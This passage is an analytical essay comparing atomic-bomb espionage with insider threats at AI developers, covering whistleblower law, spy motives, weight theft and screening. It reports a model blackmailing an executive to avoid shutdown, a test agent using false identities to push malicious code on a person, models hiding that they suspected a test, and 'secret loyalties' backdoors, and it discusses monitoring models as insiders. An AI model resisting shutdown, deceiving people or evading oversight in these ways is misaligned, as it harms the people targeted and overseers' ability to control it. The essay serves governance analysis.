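In June 2024 current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because these cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to provide anonymous ways to report concerns and to promise not to punish people who went public after other methods had failed.

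California has since met part of this demand. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These employees are protected even if the company has broken no law. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates on their response.

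This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who notices a danger has to rely on California's older law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. The protection also covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the power to act. METR is a private organisation, so the law would not clearly protect an employee who gave it information without permission. Korbak says he had permission, so his case may depend on a different question.

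Federal law offers everyone a narrower protection. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person is not liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime or other violation of law. The Act does not protect publishing the secret or sending it to a foreign government. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI employees nationwide who report serious dangers as well as crimes.

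The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report breaches inside their organisation or to the authorities. Unlike the California act, it also protects some public disclosures, for instance when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger.

None of these laws would clearly have protected Lemoine, who was worried about harm to the model and had no evidence of a danger to the public or a breach of the law. After OpenAI dismissed its three researchers, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives sent the company a letter asking it to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI had no legal duty to comply.

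## How far the atomic cases apply to AI developers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025, and no public case at an AI developer resembles those of Fuchs or Hall. Predictions about what an employee committed to a cause might do therefore have to rely partly on history. The atomic cases support such predictions only where the conditions that led people to spy in the 1940s also exist at an AI developer.

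*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work comparing AI with nuclear weapons, lists some obvious differences. AI is software, it has advanced unusually fast, and private companies lead its development. The review also points out that a comparison can give a useful warning even when the two things differ a lot. One of its examples is the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied the Manhattan Project's security breaches and warned against putting off AI safety work in the belief that developers can keep their secrets.

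### Why people might spy on an AI developer

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study supported by a Stanford Existential Risks Initiative fellowship, applies the history of the atomic spies to AI. It finds that ideology was by far their most important motive. It argues that a purely selfish person would rarely risk execution or decades in prison for money, so taking that risk requires a kind of altruism. This fits the Soviet files on the scientists, but fits those on Gold and Greenglass less well.

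The study doubts that AI spies would have the same motives, because the Soviet Union was unusual in having a creed that educated people all over the world believed in. It suggests three likelier motives:

- Nationalism is still widespread. It motivated A. Q. Khan, who took nuclear technology to Pakistan, and an employee could feel patriotic about helping a company at home.
- Many programmers believe in the open-source ideal, which opposes secrecy in software.
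- Money should matter more than it did in the 1940s, because most AI research happens in private companies, where the penalties for spying are lower.

Of these, only the open-source ideal is universalist, since its followers want to share with everyone. The study includes no case of anyone stealing AI secrets for that ideal, so it is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that it could motivate such a theft.

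### What later American spies were like

The atomic spies might have been a product of their time. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses public information on 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, and groups them by when they began.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteers | About half | 64% | 59% |
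| Main motive: money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Main motive: divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Received no payment, where known | 35% | 60% | 68% |
| Sentenced to less than five years in prison | 12% | 21% | 42% |
| Attempts or deliveries to the Soviet Union, Russia or the Eastern Bloc | 83% | 66% | 13% |

Volunteers have been common throughout, so Hall's search for a Soviet official was not peculiar to the 1940s. Since 1990, money has been the main motive for 25 people and divided loyalties for 24. Herbig defines divided loyalties as putting another country or cause before the United States, which covers communists, supporters of terrorist groups and people attached to a parent's homeland. There is no separate category for people who acted for humanity. War on the Rocks' *The Big Breach* says that hundreds of Americans spied for the Soviet Union up to 1945 because they thought communism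 offered humanity a brighter future, and that ideological spies have been rare since the late 1970s. If both sources are right, much of the recent growth in divided loyalties must come from attachment to particular countries, which supports the study's guess about nationalism.

Of the 94 people who were paid nothing across all three periods, about half were caught before they could deliver anything. Only 24 went unpaid because they were acting from ideology or divided loyalties.

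Herbig's figures give little support to the idea that lower penalties attract people who want money. Short sentences became much more common over the period, but money became a more common motive in the 1980s and then a less common one. This is a rough test, because the recent group includes more leaks and export offences, and most of these people worked for the government. Still, the figures are a reason not to assume that spies at private companies will mostly be motivated by money.

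### Comparing the two situations

| Feature | Atomic bomb project | AI developer | How well the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an insider can take | Designs that needed a vast industry | Training methods, and weights that run once copied | Fairly well for methods, badly for weights |
| Cause | Communism, with a party and a state behind it | Mostly loose views, with no handler | Badly, except for nationalism |
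| Recipient | The Soviet state | A state, a rival company, the public or an AI system | Well only for states |
| Penalty | Long imprisonment or execution | Dismissal, a lawsuit or some years in prison | Partly |
| Detection | Decrypted cables, defectors and confessions | Access records and monitoring | Badly for someone acting alone |

#### What an insider can take

The implosion design was useless without plutonium, and the Soviet Union needed several years and hundreds of thousands of workers to turn the design into a bomb. Model weights, by contrast, are already a finished product. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that the files can run to terabytes but would be trivial to copy for someone with unrestricted access. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that one compromised insider, whether moved by money, a foreign recruiter or ideology, could take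 years of research in minutes.

The recipient of a stolen model would still need computers to run it. With a thousandth of the developer's computing power, they could run only about a thousandth as many copies at the same speed. The developer would also go on to train better models, while the stolen one would stay the same.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that spying will matter less if AI advances mainly through larger training runs, because there will be no brilliant idea like implosion to steal. This is plausible for ideas, but model weights become more valuable to steal as training runs get more expensive, because a thief who copies them saves more money.

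Training methods are more like the atomic secrets. According to the study, spies took about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project. At 3,000 characters a page, that is 30 megabytes of plain text. A thief could send it all out in 24 seconds at ten megabits a second, the limit at which a one-terabyte model takes more than nine days to copy. But a thief could not copy everything. The study stresses researchers' "taste", their sense of which problems are worth working on, which they learn from experience and can't easily write down.

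An employee of an AI developer could also alter the product. *AI Integrity* (2026) discusses "secret loyalties", in which someone trains a model to serve a particular person or group without its users knowing. No known atomic spy tampered with the bomb in a similar way. *AI Integrity* rates insider threats "moderately likely" and counts ideologues among the possible culprits, but the rating is a judgement because there are too few cases to measure a rate.

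#### The cause and the recipient

Soviet recruiters could rely on the Communist Party to find sympathizers, but no similar organization exists for people who dislike corporate secrecy or welcome AI succession. These people also have no handler to encourage them and no one to collect what they take. That probably makes spying less common among them, because nearly all the atomic spies whose recruitment we know in detail had a trusted companion.

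The rate of spying in the 1940s can't be applied to AI developers. A developer with 5,000 employees would have ten spies at the Los Alamos rate of one in 500, but probably none at the rate for the whole Manhattan Project, about one in 18,000. Both rates also depended on how attractive communism was to that generation.

Hall needed a state, because only a state could build a bomb. An AI employee has more choices, and the easiest recipient to reach is the public. According to an essay published by the CIA, leaking was not a leading threat to intelligence agencies in 2003, but the internet and mobile devices have helped to make it one. In AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), Ladish, a security researcher, said he thought the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights was predictable because thousands of researchers had access to them. Someone who leaks a model to the public has to trust everyone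 who might download it, whereas Hall had to trust Stalin.

#### Penalties and detection

American law allows up to ten years in prison for stealing a trade secret and up to fifteen for economic espionage. These penalties are severe, but Hall risked execution. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests that the Atomic Energy Act, which made nuclear information secret by law, could be a model for classifying dangerous AI research. Such a law would deter some thieves, but it could also make talking to outside evaluators riskier for employees if it didn't permit those disclosures.

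Western agencies caught most of the atomic spies through information from the Soviet side. An idealist who acts alone and contacts no foreign service leaves no cables to decrypt and has no courier who can name him. An AI developer has to rely on its own records to catch him, and these can show who opened a file but rarely why. Records still give the developer an advantage over Los Alamos, where nobody could have learned much from knowing that Fuchs had read papers he needed for his job.

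According to AI Frontiers, after the contractor Edward Snowden gave National Security Agency files to journalists in 2013, the agency began monitoring its staff for unusual behaviour and requiring two authorised people to approve sensitive steps. Two-person approval works less well against friends who share a cause, as Hall and Saville Sax did.

### How precautions can backfire

Some people want AI developers to adopt something close to wartime secrecy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness* that AI developers' secrets will soon deserve as much protection as the blueprints of a bomber, but that developers now treat them like ordinary business software. *AI Security Priorities* proposes giving AI companies security clearances or something similar, which would let them divide sensitive work so that staff know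 only what they need to, and see classified warnings about threats.

The history of the bomb project suggests that vetting alone is not enough. AI Frontiers says the FBI rigorously checked all of the project's nearly 129,000 workers for links to rival governments, but the Americans did not check Fuchs, and the British cleared him despite a report that he was a communist. Vetting people for beliefs that aren't tied to a party would be harder still. Investigators could confirm party membership, but many loyal employees hold unusual opinions about AI and discuss them openly.

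Vetting for foreign ties would be easier but could exclude many of the best researchers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls insider threats a big problem because many researchers at American developers are Chinese citizens, and the Chinese government is known to put pressure on people through their families and finances. The risk is real, but AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer whom the United States deported over unproven allegations of spying and who then built missiles for China. Britain similarly eased Boris Davison out of Harwell because his parents lived in Russia, though he had done nothing wrong.

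The study adds that screening may hurt careful developers most, since the people they reject can go to competitors who worry less about safety. It also warns that secrecy tends to outlast its original purpose and may stop outsiders from noticing when an AI system behaves in ways its developer did not intend. AI Frontiers quotes the policy researcher Dean Ball, who expects top engineers to join a start-up if told to live in rural North Dakota. Sella Nevo of RAND replies that most staff don't need direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules could apply to a small group. This is a sensible answer for weights, but it works less well for training methods, which many more people have to know.

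### An engineer who fears a monopoly

Suppose an engineer at a leading developer decides that no single company should control the most capable AI, and considers secretly giving it to someone else. The engineer's reasoning would be much the same as the argument against monopoly that Hall made in the 1990s.

The engineer would first have to be right that a monopoly was coming. In 1944 no other country was close to a bomb. If a rival company will have an equally good model in six months, a theft can shorten the monopoly by six months at most. Insiders can misjudge how close their rivals are. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious than it should have been, and Western observers have at times overestimated Chinese progress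 in AI.

It is also less clear with AI than with the bomb that a second owner would make anyone safer, because a company with a copy of a model can't necessarily stop another company from misusing the original. The company with the copy could compete for customers or study the model for faults, which would be useful but much weaker than deterrence. Releasing the weights to everyone might not spread power far, because the organisations with the most computers could make the most use of the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves might run a model without its safeguards and would not face the legal and commercial pressures that restrain its developer.

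A theft could also speed up the race. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which competing teams can gain speed by neglecting safety. The danger is greatest when the teams are hostile, know about each other's progress and are nearly level. Spying tends to bring about all three conditions. A later model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe gives some support to leaking secrets, because a team that is far behind may take desperate risks, so helping it catch up can sometimes reduce the danger. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* still argues that spying would do more harm, through the hostility it causes. A reader objected that if secrecy worked perfectly, the leading team would not know it was ahead and would have to hurry anyway. This objection is fair, and it is a good reason not to base an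 irreversible decision on the model.

*Peter Jordan's quick takes* makes a more unusual argument against security. If anyone could easily steal any model, nobody would gain much by paying to train one, so weak security might slow AI development. But this argument assumes that theft is routine. After a single theft, the developer would probably tighten its security and carry on.

Hall's best excuse would also be weaker for an engineer at an AI developer today. Hall was a teenager in a secret wartime laboratory, with no regulator to write to. The engineer can argue with managers, sign a petition, resign or, in some cases, report a danger to the authorities under legal protection. These may all fail, but the engineer can try them before passing on secrets.

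If the engineer would accept any competent second party having the model, the motive is at least consistent with the monopoly argument. If the engineer would accept only one admired company or country, the motive is closer to partisan loyalty, which Kurnakov's report suggests also motivated Hall.

### A researcher who welcomes AI succession

Suppose a researcher with successionist views believes that the developer is restraining an AI system that ought to be free, and considers secretly helping the system. Hall's reasoning doesn't fit this case, because he said he wanted to protect people, while the successionist wants to help the AI system even if people lose control of the future or disappear.

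That is not a universalist ideal in the sense of a commitment to all of humanity. The successionist could answer that caring only about humans is as arbitrary as caring only about Americans, and that a true universalist would include every being that matters. This is a serious argument, but unlike Hall's, it requires that the AI system can have interests and that those interests justify putting billions of people at risk without asking them. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, says that inviting AI to share rights based on consciousness "isn't justified by the evidence" and would make AI harder to contain (quoted in Willison 2026). Rights for models would be inconvenient for Microsoft, which sells AI, but the researcher would still have to supply the missing evidence.

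The monopoly argument doesn't support the successionist either, because it is an argument for having two powers that can restrain each other, and a freed successor might have nothing to restrain it. Hall and the successionist also measure success differently. Evidence that a Soviet bomb would make war more likely could in principle have changed Hall's mind, but a committed successionist might accept that people would be less safe and help the system anyway.

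Fuchs is the better comparison, since for years he trusted a movement to build a better world. But he could have read about Stalin's trials, whereas a new AI system has hardly any record to examine. Its own statements are weak evidence, because its training shapes what it says. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, reports that when Anthropic examined the internal activity of some of its models, the models seemed to suspect a test more often than they admitted in their answers. The researcher could test the system many times, which nobody could do with Stalin, but secrecy would make it harder to get colleagues to check the results.

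We can infer little from the atomic cases about how many successionists would act secretly. But the cases do suggest that someone who hides a decision from everyone who might disagree with it is likely to miss its faults.

### Whether an AI system could recruit someone

Soviet recruiters looked for sympathetic people, won their trust and gave them tasks. An AI system might do some of this with the employees who talk to it every day. Kurnakov had about an hour to judge Hall before Hall brought out the report, while an assistant could have months of conversations about someone's work and worries. It would also resemble a friend more than a foreign official. By Herbig's count, friends or relatives recruited 41 percent of the spies since 1990 who were recruited by someone else.

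For *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked eight experts whether AI could persuade people at AI developers to weaken their control over it. The experts disagreed sharply about how well this would work. There is already some evidence that a model might try to manipulate people. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in July 2026 an AI agent in a British government test used false identities to press a real person to accept malicious code, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The person refused. The testers had given the agent internet access and turned off some safeguards, and they don't know how far it understood that its actions were real.

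Blackmail is another possibility. Graves describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model threatened to expose a fictional executive's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. Anthropic has since reported a blackmail rate near zero for a newer model. Coercion has seldom produced human spies. It was the main motive of only five of Herbig's 209 people, and all five began before 1980.

An AI recruiter would have weaknesses that Kurnakov did not. Its developer can record its conversations, change it or turn it off, and it has no country to offer as a refuge. But it could be dangerous without holding strong beliefs of its own, because someone who already wanted to help it might need only encouragement. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that the models a company uses internally can increase the harm a malicious employee does, so such an employee might no longer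 need human helpers.

### Treating AI models as insiders

An AI model with access to a company's files and systems is in some ways an insider itself. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the US government treat its models as insiders. Most official definitions of an insider refer to a person, so existing programmes may not cover AI. The paper recommends testing each model in conditions like those of its actual job, monitoring it continuously, and limiting the damage it could do if it evaded both the tests and the monitoring. In RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer suggest that the usual definition works if "entity" replaces "person". They would keep the main steps of personnel security, checking a model before trusting it and continuing to supervise it afterwards.

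Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people. Graves points out that models do not betray anyone for money, ideology or ego, so a search for debts or foreign friends would be pointless. A company can also pause a model, copy it and partly inspect its internal activity, none of which MI5 could do to Fuchs. But a hidden flaw in one employee is not shared by the rest of the staff, whereas if copies of one model did the work of 2,000 people, every copy could have the same flaw.

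The proposal is still useful, because it covers a gap that human vetting can't. But a developer that used a model to spot disloyal staff, without some independent check on the model, would risk repeating Britain's mistake with Kim Philby, a Soviet agent whom MI6 put in charge of countering Soviet espionage.

### Employees whose ideals make them safer

People who put humanity above their employer can be a security risk, as Fuchs was, but they also have a reason to object when the employer does something dangerous. Rotblat left Los Alamos and Szilard petitioned the president, and neither is known to have spied.

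Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the petition about the pace of AI development. Zvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, relays a reporter's account that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it "very important". By signing openly, they gave the company a chance to respond, which Hall never gave anyone.

Idealists may also be the best protection against misconduct by executives. *AI Integrity* warns that if AI suddenly became much more powerful, executives might feel unprecedented temptation to build secret loyalties into it. They would probably need technical staff to help, or at least to stay silent. An employee who cared more about humanity than about the company would be more likely to refuse to take part or to report the plan than one loyal only to the company.

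Suppose that 100 people at a developer hold strong ideals of this kind. The highest estimate is that about 1 percent of the best-informed people on the bomb project spied. If the same share of the 100 would spy, and one in ten would report serious wrongdoing, excluding them all would remove one possible spy and ten people who might prevent a disaster. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and a single theft could do more harm than ten reports could prevent, so this does not prove that idealists make a company safer overall. But a company needs to count the people who would report wrongdoing, as well as the spies, to work out the value of screening idealists out.
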